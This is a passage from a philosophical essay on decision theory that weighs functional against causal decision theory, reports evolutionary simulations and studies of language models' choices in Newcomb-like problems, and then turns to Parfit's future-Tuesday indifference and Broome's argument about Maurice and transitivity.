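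Schwarz also doubts that FDT is well defined. A function always returns the same output for a given input, so an agent comparing two outputs has to suppose something mathematically impossible. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from an impossibility. By that rule, if FDT favoured two-boxing, the closed box would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars and a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow from unproved claims, some of which must be contradictory. But Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no general method for working out what depends on a function's output, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. Schwarz suggests that the agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of person who pays, which is possible and would bring the theory closer to Gauthier's.

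MacAskill asks how anyone could tell whether two things compute the same function. MacAskill's example is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. The two calculators are doing different sums if the sign means the same thing on both, but the same sums in different notation if it means the opposite on the foreign one. MacAskill thinks nothing in the machines themselves determines which is true, so nothing determines whether a predictor is running the agent's procedure. Demski answers that we need facts about which computation is running anyway, for example to decide whether an organism is suffering. He adds that causal decision theorists also rely on an unexplained account of what depends on what. Still, he calls the difficulty grave and says it would seem damning to him if other theories could avoid it.

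### Fair problems

Any theory will do badly if somebody sets out to punish its users. A community could burn followers of FDT at the stake, or a mind reader could give a million dollars only to people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this and claim only that FDT appears to do best in fair problems, where the agent has accurate beliefs and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in that problem. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor cares only about which choice the agent makes, however she reaches it.

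Some restriction like this is reasonable, but it is hard to state without favouring one side. If an agent finds the second transparent box empty, that is usually because of what she would have done if she had found it full. So her behaviour "in the problem at hand" has to include what she would do in a situation that never arises.

Schwarz adds that "depends" is ambiguous. If it covers mere correlation, EDT will often do better than FDT in fair problems. If it refers to what would have happened had the agent acted differently, causal decision theorists will deny that Newcomb's problem is fair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the closed box, which the agent doesn't control. Schwarz sees a reading on which FDT does better in many fair problems, but thinks it is tailored to FDT.

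Yudkowsky and Soares raise another difficulty themselves. Suppose someone copies an agent who follows FDT and punishes anybody who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on the act, but the FDT agent can't escape it, while people who follow other theories might. That seems unfair to her. Presumably we should compare her results with those of a CDT agent who has to act differently from a copy of *himself*, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't know how to convert problems this way in general.

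Demski offers a more exact definition. He would compare theories only in one-player games that we can draw as a branching tree of chance events and choices. The player must choose the same way at any two points that look the same to her. Such a tree can't include someone who inspects the player's theory, so unfair problems can't arise. UDT is then best by definition, because it selects the policy with the highest expected payoff from the start of the tree. A causal decision theorist will ask why someone far along one branch should judge her options from the start.

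### Best by which measure?

"Does best" can therefore mean two things, and in each of these cases they favour opposite choices.

| | Averaged over the situations the agent might have faced | Given what the agent now sees |
|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker in the city | People who pay lose $10,990, and people who don't lose $990,000 | Not paying is better by $1,000 |
| Two full transparent boxes | One-boxers get $990,010, and two-boxers get $11,000 | Two-boxing is better by $1,000 |
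| Blackmail for $1,000, with 0.09% errors | People who refuse lose $900, and people who pay lose $1,000 | Paying is better by $999,000 |
| Bomb | People who take the left box die once in a trillion trillion cases, and people who take the right box always lose $100 | Taking the right box saves the agent's life |

FDT does better in every row of the first column and worse in every row of the second. MacAskill complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never settle on one measure. Sometimes they consider how much utility an agent would get if she faced a problem repeatedly, and sometimes how well she would do in possible situations other than her own. He adds that each theory does best by its own definition of expected utility, so anyone who cites FDT's success in the standard cases is assuming what they need to prove.

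Demski told MacAskill that policies should be judged by their expected utility, calculated with the probabilities the agent had before learning anything. MacAskill objected that this would have people ignore what they learn. Someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones would have to keep choosing avocado even after tasting both and finding that she prefers hummus. Demski convincingly replied that the policy with the highest expected utility at the outset is to taste both and then choose whichever sandwich one prefers. Judging policies from the outset is compatible with using new information unless something like a predictor makes what the agent sees depend on how she would respond to it.

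He also denies that the theories are on an equal footing. By their own standards, agents who follow CDT or EDT would often choose to follow FDT in their later decisions, whereas an agent who follows FDT would keep it. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise expect a correct theory to recommend its own use. The difference is real, but Kagan's objection to Gauthier applies here too. If CDT is the correct account of rational acts, the fact that it recommends adopting FDT can't make FDT correct. If CDT is mistaken, that recommendation isn't evidence for or against FDT. Some causal decision theorists, including Joyce, accept that it can be rational to arrange to follow another theory in future.

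Asking what the agent wants doesn't help either. The hitchhiker wants to live and to keep her money, but however strongly she wants both, those desires don't determine which column she should use. That would change if she cared as much about what happens in situations she might have faced as about what happens in the one she is in. But most people don't have that further desire, and someone who claims to serve any desires can't require them to have it.

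## Choosing a procedure for an agent one builds

Once the hitchhiker is in the city, she can't choose what kind of person she was in the desert. But if someone builds a machine to decide on her behalf, she can choose its procedure in advance. That choice is an ordinary act with ordinary effects, so even a causal decision theorist should choose the procedure that will serve her desires best.

### What a causal decision theorist would build

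Suppose that Dana accepts CDT and is building a machine that will face Newcomb's problem on Friday and bring her the winnings. She writes its program on Monday. On Wednesday a predictor reads the program, forecasts the machine's choice with 99 per cent accuracy, and fills the closed box or leaves it empty. The expected winnings are

- One-boxing machine: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- Two-boxing machine: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

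Writing a one-boxing program causes the predictor to expect one-boxing, so under CDT Dana should write one.

Now suppose the predictor finished its work last year. It studied Dana, predicted which machine she would build, with the same accuracy as before, and filled the box or left it empty. Dana's program can't change what is in the box, so a two-boxing machine will bring her $1,000 more either way, and she builds a two-boxer. The predictor very probably foresaw this, so the machine will probably get $1,000. A designer who followed EDT or FDT would build a one-boxer in both cases.

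The timing matters only because it bears on whether Dana's program can affect the forecast. If the predictor makes its forecast on Wednesday but relies on last year's notes about her, her program can't affect it, and she should again build a two-boxer. She would most like to build a machine that finds out where each prediction came from, then takes one box if the prediction depended on its program and two boxes otherwise. Defenders of FDT call this procedure "son of CDT".

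The machine would treat its copies in the same way. In a prisoner's dilemma, it should cooperate with a copy made from the finished program, because when Dana programs the original to cooperate, she programs the copy to cooperate too. But suppose another designer, who reasons exactly as Dana does, finished a similar machine last year. Nothing Dana writes can change that machine, so hers should defect against it. The other designer presumably reached the same conclusion, so both machines defect and do worse than if they had cooperated.

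In practice, a simple one-boxer would often be nearly as good. With a 99 per cent accurate predictor, one-boxing earns $979,000 more than two-boxing on average when the prediction depends on the program, and $1,000 less when it doesn't. If the machine couldn't tell the two kinds of prediction apart, Dana should make it one-box if more than about one prediction in a thousand depended on its program.

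These examples prove that an agent who follows CDT will sometimes build agents that don't. Causal decision theorists accept this. *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, an online essay, makes the stronger claim that any sufficiently powerful intelligence built to use CDT would soon modify itself to stop using it. This is plausible if the intelligence expects to meet good predictors. But it would turn itself into son of CDT, not FDT, and son of CDT still takes both boxes whenever the prediction rests on information from before the modification.

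The examples don't settle whether Dana's first machine acts rationally on Friday, when it leaves a thousand dollars behind. Schwarz says that a person who commits herself turns her future self into an automaton, which carries out a plan and no longer decides anything. That description fits a program whose only line tells it to take one box, but it fits less well if the machine weighs its options and concludes that it should take one box. In that case, a causal decision theorist has to say that the machine reasons badly, even though Dana had good reason to build it.

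### One question or two?

Commenters on a question-and-answer post by Buck Shlegeris on the Effective Altruism Forum argued at length over whether this matters. Shlegeris was working at the time at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares developed FDT. He found the philosophers' criticisms of FDT unpersuasive and wondered whether the critics would agree that nobody should build an agent that follows CDT.

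A commenter sympathetic to CDT argues that philosophers ask what makes a decision rational, while AI researchers ask what to build, and that rival answers to the philosophers' question mostly lead to the same designs. For instance, the commenter holds that it will usually not be rational to build a two-boxing machine, whether CDT or UDT is the correct account of rational acts.

A defender of FDT replied that these are one question. The rules of arithmetic are the same for people and calculators, so what makes a decision good shouldn't depend on whether a brain or a machine makes it. The commenter also saw no deep difference between a person who builds a machine, a machine that builds another machine, and a person who improves her own reasoning to make better decisions later.

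The CDT sympathiser accepted all of this but was distinguishing a criterion of rationality from a decision procedure, a distinction that applies to people and machines alike. This seems right, and it narrows the dispute to whether a correct criterion can recommend procedures that violate it.

The FDT defender thought this counted heavily against CDT, especially since son of CDT seems to draw an arbitrary line at the moment of its own creation. If a woman adopted son of CDT at twenty, the FDT defender argued, she would coordinate her vote with friends who came to think like her in the summer after her birthday, but not with friends who did so the summer before. The CDT sympathiser doubted that she would coordinate with either group, because changing how she decides doesn't change how they vote. The sympathiser's account of son of CDT is better. The line is no more arbitrary than CDT itself,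 because son of CDT separates what its design influences from what it doesn't, as CDT does everywhere.

The CDT sympathiser also thought UDT had a worse flaw, because it can tell people to do things that will definitely make matters worse, as in the bomb case. The FDT defender answered, much as Demski did, that an agent who follows CDT would choose to abandon a rule against such acts. The CDT sympathiser still found UDT's flaw more serious, but admitted that only an intuition supported this. Someone else compared the problem to voting, where Arrow's theorem shows that no system can satisfy every condition that seems reasonable. Perhaps no standard of rationality has all the properties people want either.

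The CDT sympathiser later became less sure that the rival standards lead to the same designs, and Dana's second machine is a case where they don't. CDT and FDT favour different programs if the predictor finished its work before she began.

### Decision theory as a theory of commitment

In July 2026, a LessWrong post proposed a truce. Suppose that defenders of FDT have been studying commitments all along, rather than decision theory. Their subject, commitment theory, would cover how people should bind their future selves to irrational choices, while decision theory would cover which choices are rational. The post invites readers to commit now to always acting in whatever way it would have been good to have committed to. People who keep this commitment will pay the driver and refuse to pay good predictors who blackmail them, without having to claim that these acts are rational.

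This lets a causal decision theorist accept most of FDT's practical advice. But the post goes too far in calling it a tautology that everyone should make the commitment. Under CDT, a person has reason to bind herself only where doing so can affect what others predict, so her commitment would exclude predictions based on what she was like before she made it. The post answers that hardly anybody has been predicting people closely enough for this exception to matter. That is reasonable for people, but less so for a machine if somebody has kept an earlier version to study.

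The post's author doubts that the truce can last, because fully justifying such choices requires metaphysics. Scott Garrabrant, then a MIRI researcher, described that metaphysics in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a published conversation with staff of the funder Open Philanthropy. In his view, FDT's defenders think of themselves as algorithms, an idea most decision theorists have not considered. If an agent is an algorithm, and a predictor runs that algorithm, then she is deciding inside the predictor as well as in front of the boxes, so she is doing more than keeping an earlier promise. The commitment reading gives the same advice without assuming that she decides in both places.

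### Is there a fact about which theory is correct?

Others doubt that there is anything to settle. *Decision Theory Anti-realism*, a LessWrong essay, compares arguments over decision theories to arguments over the best programming language. One theory is presumably better than another if following it leads to better outcomes, but the essay lists eight things this could mean, and different theories win on different readings. On one reading, a miracle overrides the agent's programming at the moment of choice, and two-boxing does better, as it did when Greene varied only the act. Another compares people who actually make each choice, and one-boxers are richer. A third compares programmers who write agents that prefer different acts.

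The comparison between programmers is ambiguous. If the predictor studied the programmers last year, those who write one-boxing programs will be richer on average, because it foresaw what each programmer would write. Yet each of these one-boxing programmers would have been $1,000 richer if they had written a two-boxing program. People who disagree about what to do in Newcomb's problem will therefore disagree about which program to write, for the same reasons.

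The essay also imagines someone falling from the Empire State Building whose decision theory recommends floating down. Floating isn't a real option, and the essay suggests that acting against the prediction in Newcomb's problem isn't one either, because the agent is predictable. A commenter replied that a theory only has to recommend a choice among the options one has, and that floating would be the right choice for someone in flying boots. The comparison is also weak because people who take one box are able to pick up the other.

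Another commenter compared decision theory to chemistry before anyone knew about elements and molecules. People then had several rough ways of thinking about materials, each useful for something, and might have concluded that none was best. They would have been wrong, because a far better theory had yet to be discovered. Someone else objected that chemists could judge theories by whether the theories helped them make useful materials, while decision theorists haven't agreed what their theories are for.

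The essay's argument weakens the success claim more than CDT, because a causal decision theorist who judges acts by their effects never relied on comparing procedures.

### Children and distant descendants

Even a precise comparison can mislead if it measures something that the agents don't want. *Decision Theory Paradox* (orthonormal, 2011) gives an example in which a powerful being repeatedly picks three agents at random from a large population, wipes their memories, and shows each of them the others' programs. The being then asks each agent in private whether it will cooperate or defect. An agent that defects gets two children, which are near-copies of itself. An agent that cooperates gets nothing for doing so, but gives three children to *each* of the other two. The three players then leave the population and their children replace them. Each agent cares only about how many children it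 has.

Agents who follow CDT always defect. Agents who follow TDT, the forerunner of FDT, know that they will all make the same choice in the same situation. If two of them meet a defector, each gets three children if both cooperate and two if both defect, so they cooperate. The defector then gets eight children, two from its own choice and six from theirs.

| Group | Children per TDT agent | Children per defector |
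|---|---|---|
| Three TDT agents | 6 | – |
| Two TDT agents, one defector | 3 | 8 |
| One TDT agent, two defectors | 2 | 2 |
| Three defectors | – | 2 |

If a share *q* of the population follows TDT, these figures give

- TDT agents: 2 + 2*q* + 2*q*² children on average
- Defectors: 2 + 6*q*² children on average

Both types average 3.5 children when *q* is one half. Whichever type is in the minority does better, so the population settles at equal numbers of each. If defecting instead gives an agent 200 children and cooperating gives each of the others 201, defectors end up outnumbering TDT agents by a hundred to one.

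*CliqueBots* do better than either by following a simple rule, which is to cooperate only when both other players are CliqueBots. When three CliqueBots play together, each gets six children, and they exploit pairs of TDT agents just as defectors do. In a population that is half CliqueBots and half TDT agents, CliqueBots average 4.5 children and TDT agents 3.5. CliqueBots also stay ahead in every other mixture and eventually take over.

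Commenters found the trick in the example, and orthonormal confirmed it: the example judges TDT agents by their share of the population many generations later, but the agents care only about how many children they have. Suppose that half the population follows TDT and the other half defects. The TDT agents average 3.5 children, but would average only 3 if they cooperated only in groups of three, as CliqueBots do. So they are right to tolerate defectors, given what they want.

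An agent that cares about distant descendants should give up that half a child. If TDT agents cooperate only in groups of three, defectors average two children and become rarer, and the TDT agents' average climbs towards six. In *Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted*, orthonormal says farsighted TDT agents crowd out the defectors and have at least an even chance against CliqueBots. This assumes they don't expect the game to end soon or care much less about later generations than about earlier ones.

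Success therefore has to be judged by the agent's own standards, and the rule that achieves it can vary with what the agent wants. TDT itself can stay the same, since it takes the agent's desires as an input and selects a different rule for each set of desires.

But the best procedure also depends on who else is in the population. Suppose 90 per cent of the population are nearsighted TDT agents. They average 5.42 children and the defectors average 6.86, so someone who adds a single machine and wants it to have as many children as possible should add a defector. No procedure can win in every population. One commenter imagined two types of CliqueBot, each cooperating only with its own type, and pointed out that no strategy could beat both.

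### FDT and CDT in simulated evolution

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, had FDT agents compete with CDT agents in three games. After each generation, Topper's program copied 1 per cent of the agents and removed 1 per cent. High scorers were more likely to be copied, and low scorers more likely to be removed. The program also changed one agent in a thousand to a random type.

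The first game was a prisoner's dilemma with 10,000 agents. Two cooperators got 7 points each and two defectors got 4 each. If only one player defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator 1. The population began with equal numbers of FDT agents, agents that always cooperated, and agents that always defected. The defectors represented CDT. Before choosing, each agent received a signal of its opponent's type that was right 90 per cent of the time. FDT agents cooperated only when the signal indicated another FDT agent. In the first generation they could expect 6.8 points a game, compared with 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators, and they went on to dominate the population.

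When signals were right 60 per cent of the time or less, FDT agents always defected and had no advantage. At about 65 per cent, they eventually took over. They also overcame a nine-to-one majority of defectors, but only because random changes kept producing new FDT agents. When Topper turned these changes off, the ratio stayed at about nine to one.

The second game used transparent boxes, with prizes of 10,000 and 1,000 and a 99 per cent accurate predictor. FDT agents averaged 9,910 and CDT agents 1,100, so FDT spread very quickly. When Topper chose the prizes and the accuracy at random, FDT quickly dominated three of six runs. If one-boxing doesn't yield more on average, FDT agents take both boxes too, and neither type has an advantage.

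In the third game, each agent guessed a number between 0 and 100, trying to get closest to two-thirds of the average guess. The population settled at about 78 per cent FDT and 22 per cent CDT. We can learn little about CDT from this, because Topper programmed the CDT agents to leave other CDT agents out of their estimates. Topper admits that this is rather shallow. CDT allows an agent to estimate what similar agents will guess, so long as it doesn't think that its own guess affects theirs.

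Topper left EDT out, although an agent who follows it would also treat its own cooperation as evidence that a similar opponent will cooperate. He told the FDT agents which other agents' choices depended on theirs, which avoids the open problem that Yudkowsky and Soares admit. Topper concludes that in the prisoner's dilemma FDT can do better than CDT but "never worse". The three-player game, in which defectors can do better than TDT agents, suggests that this doesn't extend to larger groups.

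When the signal was 90 per cent accurate, Topper's FDT agents followed almost the same rule as CliqueBots, which cooperate with whoever appears to be of their own type. Dana could build that rule into her machine without accepting FDT, because the signal depends on how she builds the machine. A causal decision theorist can accept all the results as good advice about what to build, although Topper hoped that the simulations would dissolve some philosophical questions about rationality.

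Developers of language models also influence how their models decide, though less directly. According to *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues found in 2024 that more capable models were more likely to one-box. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues told nine models how similar they were to their opponent in a prisoner's dilemma. Six went from always defecting at 0 per cent similarity to always cooperating at 100 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini always defected, while Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at 80 per cent similarity and then fell back to zero. Training can also push a model towards CDT. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) describes training Kimi K2.6 on dilemmas against copies of itself. The training scored each answer by how well it did against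 the other answers in its group, so defecting always scored at least as well as cooperating. Afterwards, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct theory. Its answers also changed on DTBench, a benchmark that Epoch AI describes as having 407 questions about Newcomb-like problems with objectively correct answers and 130 about models' attitudes. On the attitude questions, 24 of Kimi's answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. For comparison, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred FDT in all 100 samples.

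## Future Tuesdays and Maurice's holidays

So far, every agent has wanted something easy to understand, such as money, a long life or doses of vaccine. But the independence claim covers all desires, and it is harder to believe when the desires are strange.

Parfit invented a man who doesn't care about future Tuesdays. He cares a great deal about the quality of his experiences, and gives equal weight to every part of his future except Tuesdays. If he learns on Monday that he will be in agony the next day, he doesn't mind, but when Tuesday comes he minds as much as anybody else. Ahmed, in *Rational choice*, gives the example of a dental operation. The man may gladly pay in advance for an anaesthetic if the operation is on a Monday, but he won't if it is on a Tuesday, however painful the operation and however cheap the anaesthetic.

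Parfit thought it irrational to prefer the worse of two pains for no reason. The man does this when he prefers agony on a Tuesday to mild pain on a Wednesday. His only ground is that the agony will happen on a Tuesday, which is no reason to prefer it. Parfit criticises this preference without mentioning the man's other desires, but on the Humean view no preference is irrational by itself.

*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, an online essay that quotes Parfit's description, adds that a fully rational person would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is, and would start caring about every day equally. But the man may already know that the pains are equally bad. He would then be irrational only if rationality required people to care about things in proportion to how bad they are, which Humeans deny.

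Ahmed replies to Parfit that people often prefer things for no reason. Ahmed likes avocado better than broccoli, and somebody with the opposite taste couldn't change his mind by telling him he has no reason for it. On Ahmed's account, a person's choices are irrational only if some series of decisions would lead her to an outcome she would not have picked at the start. Parfit can't show the man any such series, so he can't show that the man has gone wrong by his own standards.

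The comparison with food is weak. Someone who prefers avocado will enjoy eating it, which is a good reason to choose it, whereas the man will hate his agony when it comes. But Ahmed is right that nothing else the man wants on Monday counts against his preference. Only someone who thinks desires must meet some standard besides fitting with other desires can call the preference irrational.

### Two ways of not minding Tuesdays

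The philosopher Sharon Street defended the man in her paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. Street distinguished two versions of him, as Chappell explains in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009).

In one version, his desires change at midnight. This fits Parfit's description best, since Parfit's man minds pain in the normal way while it is Tuesday. Street pointed out that his earlier and later selves then work against each other. On Monday he plans for his Tuesday self to suffer, and on Tuesday he tries to undo the plan. Suppose he has a mildly painful operation booked for Wednesday. On Monday he would pay $10 to have an agonising one on Tuesday instead, and just after midnight he would pay $100 to change back. He would end up with his original appointment and $110 less.

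This looks like the trick that makes people with cyclic preferences pay to get back what they started with, but his desires don't conflict at any one time, and he may refuse the first trade if he knows they will change at midnight. Still, nobody can say which procedure fulfils his desires best, because what he wants on Monday is the opposite of what he wants on Tuesday.

In Street's other version, the man, whom she calls Indy, has the same desires all week, so he doesn't mind Tuesday's pain even while he feels it. She imagines that his psychology runs in cycles, perhaps because of an odd evolutionary history, and that on Tuesdays he becomes detached from pain, as a Buddhist monk might distance himself from the pain of hot coals. Indy seems much more reasonable than Parfit's man, since he schedules pain for days when it won't make him suffer.

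Chappell objects that Indy doesn't really care about Tuesdays. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he might notice one day that he no longer minded pain and work out that it must be Tuesday. His indifference comes first and his belief about the date comes second. To test the desire that Parfit had in mind, Chappell offers Indy a choice between two sessions in a machine that produces experiences:

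- On Tuesday, the machine gives him intense suffering. It also convinces him that it is Wednesday, so that he can't detach himself from the pain.
- On Wednesday, it gives him moderate suffering.

If Indy chooses Wednesday, he cares about Tuesday's suffering after all. If he chooses Tuesday, he is truly indifferent to it but no longer seems reasonable.

Chappell is right that Street made the man look sane by changing what he wants. But a Humean can accept this and still deny that a man who chooses the Tuesday session is irrational. Chappell's evidence that he is irrational is that the choice seems crazy. It certainly does, but it is consistent, because a man who ranks every experience by how bad it is and which day it happens on can satisfy all the axioms.

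### Faulty means and faulty ends

Even if Parfit is right about the man, decision theorists can reply that their theory is not supposed to detect this kind of fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* recounts John Broome's example of a fault that concerns means. A guest in a burning hotel intends to live and knows that he can escape only through an open window, but he sits on the windowsill singing happily until the flames consume him. He has no false beliefs, yet he fails by his own standards. The man who ignores future Tuesdays, by contrast, books painful operations for Tuesdays, saves money on anaesthetics, and gets exactly what he wanted when he made the booking, so if something is wrong with him, it is what he wants.

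Whether anything *is* wrong with it is a question for a wider theory of reasons. The encyclopedia distinguishes between desire-based theories, on which people's reasons come from their desires, and value-based theories, on which their reasons come from what is valuable. On a desire-based theory, someone who reflects on his ultimate ends can find out only what he wants most, while a value-based theory lets him also ask whether it is worth wanting. On a value-based theory, the man presumably has a strong reason to avoid agony on any day. Strandberg, in *Neo-Humean rationality and two types of principles*, points out that anyone who holds such a theory must also explain which fundamental desires are rational, and why they are rational for everybody, whatever else a person wants. Decision theorists can do their own work without answering these questions.

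This reply preserves the independence claim but weakens the success claim. If a value-based theory is correct, it isn't true that the man *should* use whichever procedure best fulfils his desires. He would do better with a clumsy procedure that sometimes failed to book his operations for the day he wanted. The success claim then has to be conditional, covering only which procedure would best serve his desires, given that he has them. A chemist can likewise explain the best way to poison someone without implying that anybody should do it. The argument for one-boxing survives this change, since few people think it irrational to want a million dollars.

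### Maurice's choices

The reply also assumes that a theorist can check whether desires are consistent without judging whether they are reasonable. Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, argues that she can't. His example is Maurice, who has three possible holidays and chooses as follows:

- Between home and Rome, he chooses home.
- Between Rome and mountaineering, he chooses Rome.
- Between home and mountaineering, he chooses mountaineering.

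Maurice seems to violate transitivity. To represent his preferences, we would have to give home a higher utility than Rome, Rome a higher utility than mountaineering, and mountaineering a higher utility than home, which is impossible.

But Maurice explains that staying home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward, while turning down Rome would not. So "home" covers two outcomes, and he likes one much better than the other. If we treat them as separate outcomes, his preferences no longer form a cycle.

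Amartya Sen gave an example in which this kind of splitting is clearly legitimate. A guest may choose one of two pieces of fruit, and her host will eat the other. She takes a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But between the two apples, she takes the small one, because leaving the small one for her host would be rude. If we describe each outcome only by the fruit she eats, her preferences form a cycle too. The table gives utilities that fit all the choices Maurice and the guest make.

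| Utility | Maurice | Sen's guest |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Home, having turned down Rome | Big apple, leaving the orange |
| 2 | Rome | Orange |
| 1 | Mountaineering | Small apple |
| 0 | Home, having turned down mountaineering | Big apple, leaving the small one |

When the guest takes the big apple, the outcome differs between the two cases, because her host eats an orange in one and a small apple in the other. A theorist who treated these outcomes as the same would ignore something she cares about, and would wrongly judge her inconsistent for having good manners. Maurice's case is less clear. He spends the same week in the same armchair whichever holiday he turned down, and only the history differs. Still, other people may think less of him because of that history, and he may think less of himself.

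### The emptiness problem

Broome doesn't say at first whether Maurice is rational. He asks what would happen if *everyone* could do what Maurice does.

Suppose we label every outcome with the option that the agent turned down to get it. Maurice's three choices then involve six outcomes, such as home-not-Rome, Rome-not-home and Rome-not-mountaineering, and each occurs in only one choice. But transitivity applies only when two preferences share an outcome, as when someone prefers A to B and B to C. However many options there are, no labelled outcome occurs in more than one choice, so nobody's choices between pairs of options could ever violate transitivity.

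The usual argument for transitivity, about the woman who trades in a circle and pays to get A back, also fails. If she may split outcomes as she likes, she can say that she now has A-having-turned-down-C, which differs from the original A and is well worth the money to her.

Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, discusses another way to make the axiom impossible to break, which is to define "preferring" A to B as expecting more money from A than from B. Preferences would then be transitive because amounts of money are. But the definition would be useless as a guide to rational choice, since sensible people buy insurance that costs more than they expect to get back. Unlimited splitting of outcomes has the same drawback, because nobody can use a rule to guide their choices if every choice satisfies it.

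Broome considers two ways to restore the rule:

- Two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other.
- Agents may split outcomes however they like, but rationality requires them to be indifferent between two outcomes unless the difference makes it rational to prefer one.

If cowardice is not a good reason to care, then under the first of these, Maurice has only one outcome called "home", so his preferences form a cycle. The second gives him two such outcomes but requires him to value them equally, so he still can't make all three choices consistently. Either way, rationality limits what Maurice may care about, which the Humean view rules out. Broome calls people who hold that view moderate Humeans, while extreme Humeans think that rationality permits any pattern of preferences, consistent or not. He concludes that a moderate Humean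 "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

Broome's argument also applies to future Tuesdays. Parfit's man prefers agony on Tuesday to mild pain on Wednesday, and mild pain on Wednesday to agony on Wednesday. If the day makes no difference that could justify a preference, the two agonies are a single outcome under the first of Broome's rules. The man then prefers agony to mild pain and mild pain to agony. A Humean who calls him strange but consistent has therefore already let him treat the same agony on different days as different outcomes, and Broome will ask her which distinctions between outcomes she would not allow.

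She might hope for a rule that doesn't mention reasons. Buchak (2009), in *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a review of a book by José Luis Bermúdez, discusses the proposal that two descriptions count as different outcomes only if they report different facts. In an example from Frederic Schick, a surgeon operating on a murderer gives different utilities to "the patient lives" and "the murderer lives". The rule forbids this, because the patient is the murderer. But it allows the labels above, because there is a factual difference between Maurice turning down Rome and turning down mountaineering, and between a Tuesday and a Wednesday. A purely factual rule therefore leaves transitivity almost as empty as before.

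Buchak reports Bermúdez's objection that to apply Broome's own rule, we need to know which preferences are rational, but we wanted decision theory to help us find that out. This is a serious problem for anyone who hoped to assess people's choices with decision theory alone. The objection doesn't save the Humean position, though, since Broome's conclusion is that consistency is not enough.

### Giving up transitivity

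Another response is that Maurice's preferences need no explanation, because cyclic preferences can be rational. Ahmed takes this view and has an answer to the argument about trading in circles.

Suppose Maurice doesn't care about looking cowardly but still has the same cycle of preferences. He has a week at home booked. On each of three mornings, a travel agent will let him exchange home for mountaineering, mountaineering for Rome, or Rome for home, for one cent. If Maurice works backwards from the last morning, comparing two outcomes at a time, he accepts all three offers. He ends up at home with three cents less than if he had refused them all.

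Ahmed thinks Maurice should instead ask which of the available outcomes would satisfy him. If he would be happy with any of them except paying three cents to stay at home, he can refuse the first morning's offer. With only two mornings left, he can then make at most two exchanges, so he can't end up with that outcome. According to Ahmed, no argument that starts from Maurice's own choices could persuade Maurice that this way of planning is mistaken.

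This shows that the trick works only on people who plan in a certain way. But Ahmed's weaker requirement also needs a limit on splitting outcomes. He describes someone who would most like to drink exactly one glass of wine at a party but who, when choosing between any two amounts, always takes the larger. If she accepts a first glass, the host will offer her a second. She will therefore drink either nothing or two glasses, never one, so Ahmed counts her as irrational. She could escape this charge by saying that drinking one glass after refusing a second is a different outcome from simply drinking one glass, and that she never wanted the former. Broome's problem therefore arises for any consistency requirement, not only transitivity.

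### Does Maurice care about the difference?

*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017), an article in the journal *Topoi*, describes how James Dreier tried to save the Humean view in 1996. Dreier would ask Maurice to imagine comparing mountaineering with staying at home *as it is when the alternative is Rome*. If Maurice prefers that version of staying at home, he cares about what he is turning down, and his choices are rational. If he hadn't noticed the cycle, or noticed it and didn't care, he is irrational. Dreier doesn't ask whether cowardice is worth caring about, so his test doesn't rank desires.

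The *Topoi* article gives two counterexamples. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice, but for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home. She loves Rome even more, but she gets homesick if she goes there when she could have stayed at home. Her choices seem as reasonable as Maurice's, yet she fails Dreier's test because she prefers mountaineering to staying at home whatever the alternative was. Alanis is like Mauricette, except that she happens to prefer a week at home to mountaineering when the alternative was Rome. She passes the test, but that preference doesn't explain her choices.

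These examples refute the exact wording of Dreier's test but not the idea behind it. If we ask Mauricette, we learn that she does care about the difference between going to Rome when she could have stayed at home and going when she couldn't. The article replies that people would then have to check a great many imaginary comparisons before they could claim to be rational. That seems exaggerated, because only someone whose choices appear to form a cycle needs to explain them, and Maurice and Mauricette can each do so in a sentence.

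A harder problem is that Maurice could never choose between the two options Dreier asks about, mountaineering and staying-at-home-when-the-alternative-is-Rome, because if mountaineering is on offer, the alternative isn't Rome. Broome (1999), in *Ethics out of Economics*, adopts a definition common among economists, on which a person prefers A to B if she would choose A given the choice. On that definition, it is unclear whether Maurice has any preference of the kind Dreier asks about. Dreier therefore needs desires to be states of mind that people can report or discover, and that exist whether or not anyone can act on them.

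If desires are like that, Dreier can answer Broome. As Broome says, choices alone never violate transitivity, but choices together with what the person cares about can. A man who makes Maurice's choices but cares only about where he spends the week is inconsistent, and the Humean can say so without telling anyone what to care about.

In a related argument from 1991, Philip Pettit said that people care about options because of their properties. For instance, John wants to see a film tonight, but going would disappoint his mother, who hoped to spend the evening with him. Going has one property he likes and one he dislikes. Pettit concluded that decision theory depends on our everyday understanding of people, because we need that understanding to decide which outcomes count as the same. The *Topoi* article finds this last step unsupported.

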